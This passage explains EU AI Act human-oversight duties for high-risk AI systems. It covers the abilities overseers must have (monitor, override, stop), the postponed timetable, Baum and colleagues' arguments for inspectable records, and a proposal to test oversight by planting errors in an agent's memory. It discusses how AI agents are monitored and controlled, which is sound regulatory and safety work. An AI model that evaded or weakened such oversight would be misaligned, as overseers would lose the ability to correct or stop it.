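Providers, the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

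- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

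The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the date in the current text of the Act may be later.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14, and that records people can inspect help meet the duty to monitor. They also argue that organisations should delay using a high-risk agent if developers can't yet make it open to this kind of oversight. Whether using it anyway would break the law depends on the case.

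A memory page could help someone overseeing a hiring agent notice that the agent had confused two applicants. But having a page or an approval button is weak evidence that the oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, and how much time and mental effort this takes. A provider could measure these by planting errors in a test copy of the agent's memory and having overseers review it at the end of a normal working day.
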